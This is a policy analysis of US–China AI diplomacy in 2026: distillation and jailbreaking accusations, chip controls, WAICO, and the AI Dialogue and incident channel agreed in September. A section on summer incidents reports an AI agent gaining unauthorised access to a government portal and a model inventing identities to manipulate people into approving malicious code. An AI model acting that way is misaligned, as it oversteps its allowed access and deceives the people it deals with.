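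Other Chinese analysts connect it with the chip controls. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a study by a Chinese open-source institute that contrasts an inclusive path, centred on WAICO, with an American one built on export controls and exclusive groups. This is close to the second reading, but it is one institute's argument and doesn't show what officials intended.

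According to the Fudan scholars, American hawks believe that China joins AI talks to delay the separation of the two countries' technology industries and gain time to catch up. This argument concerns bilateral talks and does not fit WAICO well, because WAICO gives China no access to American technology and most of its members have less advanced AI than China does.

Beijing's conduct after Washington made concessions suggests that the organisation is not a bargaining chip. If it were, Beijing would probably have slowed down or offered to drop it once American controls eased. Washington allowed H20 sales in July 2025, suspended its half-ownership rule that November and approved the H200 in December, but Beijing still signed and ratified the treaty in 2026. Beijing would also struggle to trade away a body that 37 other governments have joined.

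Beijing probably wants influence over AI rules for its own sake and uses the proposals to attack chip controls as well. The attack takes up part of one recommendation out of eleven, and the charter barely repeats it. The proposals can be sincere and still serve China's interests, since a platform that matches poor countries with AI suppliers will bring business to Chinese companies. There is little public sign so far that the proposals have made American restrictions harder to maintain. Washington did relax its rule on subsidiaries in 2025, but because Beijing had threatened the supply of magnets.

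## Beijing, May 2026: an agreement to talk, announced by one side

While Beijing was recruiting members for its AI organisation in 2026, it was also interested in talks on AI with Washington alone. It secured a promise of such talks when Trump visited Xi on 14 and 15 May. The White House fact sheet on the visit does not mention AI, and China's foreign ministry did not announce the talks until four days after the summit, when a reporter asked about them. The talks began four months later.

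### The moves before the summit

Trump had planned to visit Beijing at the end of March, but the two governments postponed the summit because of the war in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Xi Summit Stays on Track Despite China’s Iran Concerns* (2026). The eight-week period leading up to the new date started on 19 March.

| Date | Side | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 15–22 April | United States | Members of the House introduce a bill to punish the copying of American AI models, and a committee approves it |
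| 23 April | United States | The White House accuses Chinese entities of copying models on an industrial scale |
| 24 April | United States | The State Department tells its diplomats to warn other governments, and protests to Beijing |
| About 24 April | China | Bloomberg reports that Beijing may make AI companies get approval before seeking American investment |
| 27 April | China | The state planning agency blocks Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus |
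| 6 May | Both | The Wall Street Journal reports that the two governments are considering AI talks |
| 13 May | United States | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joins Trump's plane in Alaska |
| By 14 May | United States | The Commerce Department has licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy H200 chips |

The American accusations concern distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A company sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, gaining some of the stronger model's abilities at a small part of the original cost. Developers also distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. According to O'Brien (2026), in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, Anthropic accepts that distillation can be legitimate but objects when competitors use it to acquire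 abilities they did not develop.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic cited 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like ordinary busy customers. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told O'Brien that separating such traffic from legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

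Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, took up the complaint in a memorandum on 23 April. He wrote that entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. The campaigns used proxy accounts and jailbreaking (writing prompts that get around a model's restrictions), according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). Kratsios promised to help American companies detect the campaigns and to explore ways to punish those responsible, but he imposed no penalties.

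The State Department's cable of 24 April named the same three companies as Anthropic had. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the cable was partly meant to warn other countries about the dangers of using models distilled from American ones. The warning was therefore partly for foreign governments and companies choosing between American and Chinese models. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model, adapted for Huawei's chips, on the same day.

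China's embassy in Washington called the accusations "groundless". Scholars at Fudan University described them as the start of a new round of technology controls. The public evidence comes mostly from the American companies that say they are the victims. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have reported large campaigns, so some copying very probably took place. But Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how much any Chinese laboratory depends on copying.

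### A weaker threat than in 2015

The House bill would give officials 180 days to identify the companies responsible. Officials would publish a list, the Commerce Department would consider restricting the companies' access to American technology, and the president could freeze their American assets. Just Security notes that the bill says the president "may" freeze the assets, and argues that this discretion gives him leverage, because he can decide not to if the companies stop.

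Obama had used a similar threat in 2015, and Xi promised not to support commercial cyber theft. The 2026 threat was much weaker. In 2015 officials were talking about sanctions within two weeks, while the House bill was not yet law and would have begun with a six-month inquiry. Sanctions would also have hurt American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had recently acknowledged basing its latest product on a Moonshot model.

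Beijing had further reason to doubt the threat. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* reports that in December 2025 the administration paused plans to punish China for Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American telephone networks, because officials feared sanctions would damage the trade deal. Chan predicted in April that Trump might not want to "rock the boat" before seeing Xi. Neither government reported a Chinese promise on distillation after the summit.

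Trump also weakened the American position on theft. On the flight home he said he had raised cyber attacks with Xi, who responded by complaining about American ones. Trump added that "what they do, we do too", which blurred the distinction American officials had insisted on in 2015 between ordinary spying and stealing for companies.

There is little sign that Kratsios wrote the memorandum for the summit. The companies had been complaining since February, and the memorandum would have come out after Trump's visit if he had travelled in March as planned. No official is known to have offered to drop the accusations in exchange for anything.

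### Manus and the H200

China's largest move also aimed to keep technology at home. In December 2025 Meta bought Manus, a startup whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. On 27 April 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to withdraw from it in a one-line statement, according to *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026).

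The Standard's *China blocks foreign acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026) noted that the decision could add another difficult subject to the summit. But the decision gave China little leverage. Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies told the Miami Herald that it was "largely symbolic", because the money and the technology had already changed hands. China already bans Facebook and Instagram, so it has few ways to put pressure on Meta. Its main options are to stop Manus's executives from travelling or force them to resign.

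The intended audience was probably other Chinese founders. According to Fortune (2026), Beijing had already warned Moonshot and ByteDance as it considered the rules on American investment. A founder who stays in China loses access to American money and chips, while one who moves abroad now risks having Beijing cancel a sale.

The deadlock over the H200 lasted up to the summit. Beijing was still telling its technology companies to wait, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, and Nvidia had delivered none of the approved chips, according to Aaj News' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang was not among the 16 business leaders on the White House's first list for the trip, but he boarded the president's plane when it stopped for fuel in Alaska on 13 May. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition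 and Cooperation* (2026) cites Nvidia sources who said the company had arranged this two days earlier. Some observers took his presence as a hint that Washington wanted the sales to go ahead, but the first deliveries did not come until August.

### How AI safety reached the agenda

Mythos, the Anthropic model with strong cyber abilities, better explains why the presidents discussed AI safety than any of these moves does. It had exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, and banks were making urgent repairs, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

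In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described how Chinese thinking about Mythos changed. Beijing first treated the model as American hype, or an excuse to deny Chinese companies access. It then began to worry that American companies would build such tools and keep them from China, while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure remained open to attack. Talks with Washington offered a way to ask about a model that Chinese engineers could not examine themselves.

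On 6 May the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering AI talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side, and Beijing had not chosen anyone to lead its own, according to Reuters' *US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI*. Bessent already ran the trade negotiations with China, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had left his full role in March.

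The Daily Signal reported that the possible subjects for the talks were AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools. Bessent described something narrower to CNBC on 14 May, saying the two governments would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. This was the easiest of the three subjects to agree on, because terrorists and criminals threaten both countries. It also let the two governments avoid discussing their own militaries' use of AI.

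Bessent said China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead, and that Washington would put American best practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world". Beijing could hardly describe the talks to its own public in those terms.

### Why the presidents hardly discussed chips

Specialists had expected chips to be near the top of the agenda. On 14 May the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls were "not a major topic of discussion". The next day Trump said that the subject "didn't come up", then said that it did and that "something could happen on that". He also said that China had not approved purchases of the H200 because it wanted to develop its own chips.

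One explanation is that Beijing no longer urgently wanted relief. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the silence partly to Beijing's "reduced urgency" as China pushes for self-sufficiency. Chinese designs made up more than 41 per cent of the AI chips shipped within China in 2025, according to Fudan University, and V4 showed that a leading Chinese model could run on Chinese-designed chips. Beijing's refusal to let companies buy chips that Washington had approved is stronger evidence, because it deprived those companies of computing power.

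But Lee says China's top AI companies still wanted the American H200 chip, especially for work that Chinese chips could not do well. She describes a dispute inside the Chinese government between officials who wanted faster AI development and security officials who feared dependence on American chips.

The American terms also deterred Beijing. Nvidia has to pay Washington's charge on each sale and send the chips to the United States for testing, which raised fears in China that someone could tamper with them there. The Fudan scholars think Beijing is unlikely to accept approval on such conditions as a substitute for normal trade, which suggests that it still wanted relief, but on different terms.

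Beijing also had an interest in preventing new controls. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who also wrote for DigiChina, thought the summit was mainly meant to renew the Busan understanding that neither government would escalate, whether with American chip controls or Chinese limits on rare earths. The summit did not appear to renew it. When reporters asked Greer about extending the trade truce, he replied, "We'll see about that", though he said both sides were willing. Triolo suspected that each government was divided over the terms.

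Washington had its own reasons to avoid the subject. It had already approved H200 sales to China, so its next offer would have been Blackwell chips, and Congress was moving toward tighter controls. The House committee that approved the distillation bill had also advanced the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines. After the summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell the best American technology to a country that could copy and overtake it. The presidents did agree on a new trade board, but it covers only "non-sensitive goods", a phrase that seems to exclude advanced chips.

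The argument about reduced urgency therefore seems right for the H200 but not for export controls as a whole. Trump had already made the offer that was easiest for him, and Beijing had little left to ask for that he could easily grant.

### What each government published

Neither government's main list of results mentions the AI talks. The White House fact sheet of 17 May does not mention AI or chips. Foreign Minister Wang Yi briefed the press on 15 May. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) lists new exchanges on subjects from military relations to tourism, but none on AI.

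| Subject | White House, 17 May | Wang Yi, 15 May |
|---|---|---|
| AI talks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Trade and investment boards | The "cornerstone" of the agreement | One of several economic results |
| Purchases | 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of farm goods a year | No figures |
| Rare earths | China will address American concerns about shortages | Not mentioned |
| Taiwan | Not mentioned | The "most important issue" between the two countries |
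| Basis of the relationship | "Fairness and reciprocity" | Cooperation, limited competition and respect for core interests |

China announced the agreement on 19 May. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, told a daily briefing that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date, agenda or names. He spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but did not mention the non-state actors central to Bessent's account.

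The American confirmation came in television interviews, which Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* transcribes. Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". Trump was much less definite. He told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, meaning limits to keep AI safe, but when asked whether the two countries would set any up, he answered, "That could be." He said it was hard to agree on guardrails while competing, then added that "we want to have some". Trump therefore confirmed that the presidents discussed the subject, but only Bessent confirmed that they agreed to hold talks.

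When one government's readout omits an item, the evidence that the two sides agreed on it is normally weak. Both governments' main texts omitted the agreement to talk, but it proved real when they began the talks in September. Readouts are evidently a better guide to what governments want to publicize than to everything they have settled.

The White House probably left the AI talks out of its fact sheet because it wanted to advertise sales, though no official has given a reason. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Trump was looking for visible results before the November elections, and the White House promised benefits for American workers, farmers and industry in the fact sheet's title. AI talks with no date would have added little to those benefits. Announcing them would also have been awkward three weeks after the charge that China was stealing American models.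 By leaving the news to Bessent, the administration could start the talks without having promised them in writing.

Beijing gained status from its announcement. Guo called China and the United States the "two leading AI powers", which put them on the same level even though the US president was saying that his country led "by a lot". The announcement also fitted China's claim to be a responsible voice on AI governance, two months before it signed up other countries to its organisation in Shanghai. And once Beijing had announced the talks, Washington would have had to explain why if they never took place.

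### "Constructive strategic stability"

Both governments reported that the presidents had agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which Chinese texts often shorten to "constructive strategic stability". American and Soviet arms negotiators used "strategic stability" to mean that neither side could gain by launching nuclear weapons first. According to Liu, "strategic stability" still usually refers in Washington to reducing the risk of war between rivals.

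The fact sheet adds only that the relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity", which is the language of trade disputes. Wang gave a much longer definition in four parts. Cooperation should be the mainstay of the relationship, competition should stay within "proper limits", differences should remain manageable, and the two countries should be able to expect peace. He made the last part conditional on each side respecting the other's political system, core interests and "right to development", and observing the three joint communiqués, the documents from 1972 to 1982 that set out how the two governments deal with Taiwan.

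Beijing could use Wang's definition to argue that a new American chip rule violates China's right to development and therefore breaks what the presidents agreed, while Washington could use the American definition to argue that limits on rare earths are unfair and break it too. Neither definition includes a way to settle such a dispute.

Liu thinks Beijing gained more from the phrase, because Trump appeared to accept, at least in words, a Chinese framework for the relationship. Beijing can quote the phrase for years, even if purchases of aircraft and soybeans are delayed. Wang said it would guide relations for "the next three years and beyond", roughly the rest of Trump's term. But Junmin Wang of the University of Memphis notes in DigiChina that the US government had adopted the term "strategic stability" in February 2026, so Beijing may have supplied the definition more than the idea.

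The phrase did not stop either government from acting against the other. By late July the Trump administration had announced plans to ban Chinese robots and power inverters on security grounds. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the trade talks who complained that China had "continued to escalate".

### Waiting for the talks, June to September

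In May Bessent said that AI meetings could start within four to eight weeks, which would have meant late July at the latest. On 21 July, *Exclusive-US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (Chen, 2026) reported that the talks would probably take place just before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. Bessent was still due to lead the American side. The two governments had not settled the place, the agenda or the other participants, and Beijing expected to spend another month deciding which ministries to send.

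The American government was also still working out its own policy. In June Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process in which companies submit advanced models for security testing before release. The administration had not published the criteria for these tests by early September. According to Domino Theory, the process covers only closed models, which excludes Chinese open-weight ones. Analysts told Chen that Beijing wanted to ask about Mythos, how Washington would control the release of later models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models.

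One of Chen's sources said that Beijing wanted technical discussions rather than political ones. American participants had complained that the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024 focused on politics rather than technical questions. Triolo expected the first meeting to settle only basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence). MacCarthy and Schonander urged the two governments to keep the talks modest.

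The accusations of copying continued while officials prepared for the talks. In June Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to help build its K3 model. On 21 July, the day of Chen's report, Bessent said on television that Washington was finding the "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones and could impose sanctions for theft, according to MeriTalk. If he meant this as pressure before the talks, Beijing neither made a public concession nor withdrew.

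The trade negotiators kept meeting, but there is little sign that they discussed AI. Bessent and Greer spoke to Vice Premier He Lifeng by video for more than an hour in late July to prepare for Xi's visit. In a statement to Axios afterwards, Bessent mentioned rare earths, farm goods and the two new boards, but not AI.

Most of the known contacts on AI that summer were unofficial or preparatory. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs a private US–China dialogue on AI, sounded out Chinese officials on American proposals. In the last week of August, the two sides discussed guardrails in Beijing at a "Track 1.5" meeting, where officials take part unofficially alongside private experts. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina a few days later, Kratsios met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, and called the conversation "great". Bessent said his exchanges on AI at a G20 finance meeting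 were "limited".

Both governments also signed the Carolina Principles in North Carolina, a G20 text that discourages new AI-specific laws. China already has several such laws and rules, covering everything from deepfakes to chatbots, and did not repeal them. Signing therefore let it show some agreement with Washington before the talks while giving up little.

By 4 September the agenda was clearer, according to *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). Washington wanted the two countries to jointly monitor cyber attacks carried out by AI, and had suggested that American and Chinese laboratories "police themselves" and share information to prevent them. It also planned to raise distillation, which would bring the April dispute into the safety talks. Beijing was considering He Lifeng to lead its side, or Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Communist Party's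 top leadership who coordinates policy on AI and chips.

Chinese officials had repeatedly told their American counterparts that they regarded the talks as a major result for the coming summit. Washington sounded less committed. A White House official said it had no AI meeting planned for mid-September, according to Gulf Daily News' *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*, and a Treasury spokesperson said the two sides "may meet in October". This gave Washington some leverage, since Beijing wanted the meeting before 24 September and Washington could delay it. But no public record shows that Washington asked for anything in return, and the administration may simply not have been ready. The two teams discussed AI alongside their trade consultations, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September, three days before Xi met Trump in Washington.

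## Washington, September 2026: a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents

The AI talks that Beijing had announced in May began in New York on 20 September 2026, four days before Xi met Trump at the White House. After the visit, both governments announced, in almost identical wording, an AI Dialogue and a direct line for warning each other of AI incidents. They had never before agreed on a way to warn each other about AI.

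### What each government wanted

Three weeks before the summit, Gupta (2026) wrote in *Xi-Trump September Summit* that the Americans mainly hoped to keep relations stable and predictable, while the Chinese wanted more substance. Gupta thought Xi needed, among other things, a "splash on AI safety" from the visit, with more to follow before China hosted the APEC leaders in Shenzhen in November. That schedule may explain why Chinese officials pressed for AI talks before 24 September while the US Treasury was still suggesting October. Talks that began in September could produce a second result in time for Shenzhen.

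According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators claimed instead that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China signed up 28 other countries to its AI organisation in July. But the two presidents had agreed in May to hold the talks, before those countries signed.

Some American conservatives hoped the summit would do very little on AI. In a Heritage Foundation paper, *Xi Comes to Washington*, Harding (2026) urged Trump to refuse any deal that sent more advanced chips to China, and advised officials to be sceptical of AI guardrails that Washington could not verify or enforce. The two governments did not agree on any guardrails in September.

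Both governments continued to act against each other's technology companies during the eight weeks before the visit. In early August China tightened its export controls on drones and opened a security review of products from Palo Alto Networks, an American cybersecurity company. Gupta described these and similar steps as replies to earlier American ones, and thought both sides were keeping their measures too small to endanger the summit.

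The main American move on AI came on 8 September, when three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site. In April the State Department had named only three companies. China responded to the new accusation but still attended the talks twelve days later, and neither government's AI clause mentions distillation. The accusation seems to have won no concession, though no official is known to have intended it to.

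### A summer of AI incidents

Public alarm about AI grew sharply before the summit. In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August the public learned that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes both cases and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

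Company leaders then asked for stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Amodei argued that stricter regulation would require US–China cooperation, but warned that China must not become the dominant AI power.

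At first, Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to keep the United States ahead. The subject was harder to dismiss by the week of the summit, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Altman attended the state dinner for Xi the next evening.

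This pressure came too late to explain the talks, which officials had been planning since at least July. It may have made the incident channel more attractive, because it would let both presidents respond to the alarm without restricting any company. In the week of the summit, OpenAI called for secure channels between governments and operators of critical infrastructure, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been working on the idea since at least the previous weekend.

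Huxiu proposes another origin for the channel. On 18 September CNN reported that during the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence analyst in US special operations forces had used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the intelligence report and found it baseless. CNN cited four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was not aware of the matter.

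Huxiu points out that the New York talks began two days after CNN's story, but acknowledges that neither government has connected the two. The dates prove little, because by 4 September Washington had already suggested that American and Chinese laboratories share information to prevent cyber attacks. Some American officials had known about the ship since the spring, so they could have had it in mind all summer. But finance and trade officials negotiated the channel, and the armed forces would probably have a larger part if a military near miss had been the reason for it.

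### Eight hours in New York

Beijing chose its trade negotiator, He Lifeng, over Ding Xuexiang to lead its side. He met Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer for eight hours at JPMorgan's headquarters, according to Huxiu. They discussed tariffs, the new boards of trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce, as well as AI.

On AI, Bessent concentrated on the incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent also wanted later meetings to consider protocols for critical threats. *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026) gives his examples as AI agents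 that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In May he had spoken only of keeping powerful models away from such groups. By September he also included failures of the models themselves, which could start in either country's laboratories.

China's commerce ministry described the meeting on 24 September as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026). Diplomats from the two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, outside the trade consultations. Putting AI under the trade consultations gave the subject to the two officials who, apart from the presidents, have the authority to trade concessions. The people discussing AI safety were also bargaining over tariffs and rare earths that day, so either side could easily make progress on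 one subject depend on another.

According to Huxiu, Greer said chip export controls were not on the agenda. Leaving them out probably made it easier to discuss risk than it had been in Geneva. Beijing also had less need to raise them in talks on AI, because the trade truce had already suspended the American export rule it most wanted to stop, the one on subsidiaries.

### The two texts, clause by clause

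Late on Friday, 25 September, the White House published its fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Within five hours, the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* had posted the Chinese list of eight results. An English version followed the same day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) and on the State Council's website. Neither government's list of results in May had mentioned AI talks.

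The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which quotes the fact sheet.

| Clause | White House | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" in place of "SI" |
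| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | They "agreed to establish" a channel for "SI incidents" | They "agree to establish" a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |
| Basis of the relationship | "Respect, fairness, and reciprocity" | The same |
| Tariffs | Better treatment for $30 billion of goods each way | Reciprocal reductions covering $30 billion |
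| Coal | China plans to import at least 10 million tonnes in both 2027 and 2028 | Not mentioned |

Agreeing on the dialogue's purpose is a real change from Woodside, where the two governments announced the same talks with different aims. This time both published the phrase "risks and benefits," which includes something for each side. It is also vague enough for China to argue that access to chips is one of the benefits.

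The White House described the dialogue as already established, which was reasonable after the New York meeting. It said the two governments had agreed to establish the channel, but neither text gives a date for opening it.

The difference between "by" and "in" November could have mattered. The American phrase sets a deadline, so officials could have met in October, as the Treasury had once suggested. The Chinese original allows only November, the month of the Shenzhen summit. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026) translated the American phrase into Chinese as "before November", and on that reading a mid-November meeting would have satisfied the Chinese text but missed the American deadline. Both governments probably had the Shenzhen summit in mind, and the White House may simply have wanted more freedom over the date.

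Like the English word "incident", the Chinese *shijian* can mean a deliberate act as well as an accident, so it does not settle what the channel covers. Under either text, officials could use the channel for a model that escapes its developers' control, or for an attack that one government suspects the other of launching.

Outside the AI clause, the White House added "respect" to the "fairness and reciprocity" it had used in May. Diao Daming of Renmin University said on Chinese state radio (2026) that the word meant respect for each country's social system, path of development and core interests. Beijing had asked for much the same in May.

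### "Super intelligence" or "artificial intelligence"?

Trump introduced the new name in September. He said that "artificial" made the intelligence sound "fake" and that all American government documents would use "super intelligence". The White House then listed the name among the things he and Xi had agreed on.

Beijing did not adopt the name "super intelligence". The Chinese original uses *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary term for artificial intelligence, three times in the AI clause, and the official English translation has "AI". Asked about the name on 26 September, the foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice and respects it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Two days later its spokesman Guo Jiakun still called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". Only the White House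 has reported an agreement on the name, and it may have been describing a polite remark by Xi.

The difference in terms has had no visible practical effect. Each government uses its own term for the same technology, and their clauses on the dialogue and the channel otherwise correspond. The term "super intelligence" could cause confusion because AI researchers use it for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. Trump applies it to AI in general, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident would have little support for claiming that an ordinary chatbot's failure is not an "SI incident".

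In a treaty, the lawyers would have had to define the term or state that the two names mean the same thing. The presidents could leave the question open because neither government had accepted a legal duty that depended on the answer. Beijing also gave up nothing by replying courteously, and it avoided an argument with Trump over a word he cared about.

### What the presidents said

In his opening remarks on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI is "always under human control and serves the well-being of the people". He also told Trump that they could guard together against the misuse of AI, and that each country should develop its strengths instead of defending itself against the other. The last remark was presumably a mild complaint about export controls.

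Trump was less interested in new rules. That morning he wrote on social media that superintelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). He did not explain what "it" meant, but he had recently played down the need to slow AI development, telling reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins".

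Trump sounds more cooperative in Sputnik's account of the meeting, which appears to follow the Chinese readout. In that account, he tells Xi that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should maintain their dialogue and strengthen cooperation. China's account of Woodside also included an offer of AI cooperation from Biden that did not appear in the American readout. Trump may well have said something like this in private, but his own post is better evidence of what he was willing to tell American voters.

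The agreement includes neither president's main point. Human control is missing from both AI clauses, although Xi had called for it and both governments had accepted it in Lima for nuclear weapons. Xi's remark did not commit China to anything, because it came with no rule or test. Trump's reluctance is a likely reason the text has no guardrails, though no published draft shows that Beijing proposed any.

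US and Chinese officials also disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supported it but wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, and repeated that the United Nations should have a central role in governing the technology. The two governments can hold talks for some time without settling this, but Washington is unlikely to accept any result that Beijing could present as a step towards a world regulator.

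### The summit's most lasting result, or a nearly empty one

The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reports that analysts expected the AI dialogue to matter more in the long run than the trade truce. Diao thought it could provide "dual-engine" leadership for world AI governance, but as a scholar speaking on state radio, Diao was unlikely to call Xi's visit a disappointment. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the more modest view that the summit as a whole brought no major breakthrough but that its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

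The text partly supports this view. The coal purchases end in 2028 and the truce needs repeated extensions, while the AI clause has no end date. But the Woodside agreement on AI talks had no end date either, and it led to only one meeting. The September agreement started from a better position because officials had already met and had a month set for the next meeting, and both governments had published the same purpose. If the dialogue lasts, it will probably be because the presidents keep meeting and want something to announce.

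Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the US and Chinese governments both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's value for global competition "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

As it stood in September, the agreement on a channel for AI incidents had almost no substance, and the agreement on a dialogue had somewhat more. The two governments promised the channel in a single sentence, without naming the offices at either end or requiring anyone to use it. They left out most of what older agreements on reporting accidents specify. The promise still has some value, because an official who wants to call the other capital about an AI failure can now cite a published agreement between the presidents.

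In the case of the Chinese cargo ship, American officials could have used a working channel to ask Beijing about the cargo before sending troops, or to explain the mistake afterwards, but the text would not have obliged them to do either. They might have preferred a military line, since the Chinese list separately includes a promise of a memorandum on crisis communication between the armed forces "as soon as possible".

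The channel also needs a threshold for alerts. Huxiu reports that CLTR, a British research group, counted 306 cases in July 2026 in which AI escaped human control, or about ten a day. Few of these can have been serious enough for a call between governments. The American proposal would have limited alerts to threats to national security. According to Huxiu, the two sides had not agreed who would decide which incidents qualified, and Beijing did not want Washington to set the definition alone.

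## Shenzhen, November 2026: new chip limits, then "minimum guardrails"

The September agreement set the AI Dialogue's next exchange for November, when Trump was to visit Shenzhen for the APEC summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that senior officials would meet there to discuss AI risks and the incident channel, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal. In the ten days before the presidents met, Washington offered China an exchange on testing AI models and then restricted the computing power that Chinese companies could rent abroad, with the Treasury involved in both moves.

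### Bessent's offer of 10 November

Bessent spoke in New York at the sixtieth-anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private group that promotes contact between the two countries. He described a fuller agenda for the dialogue than either government had published in September. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep the technology under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also repeated the September promise of a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

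Before releasing a model, developers test it, for example by asking it to break into a practice network and seeing how far it gets. Governments can compare their methods for such tests without revealing the results, so two rivals can discuss testing more easily than most subjects. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that revealed nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could hold back even those, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

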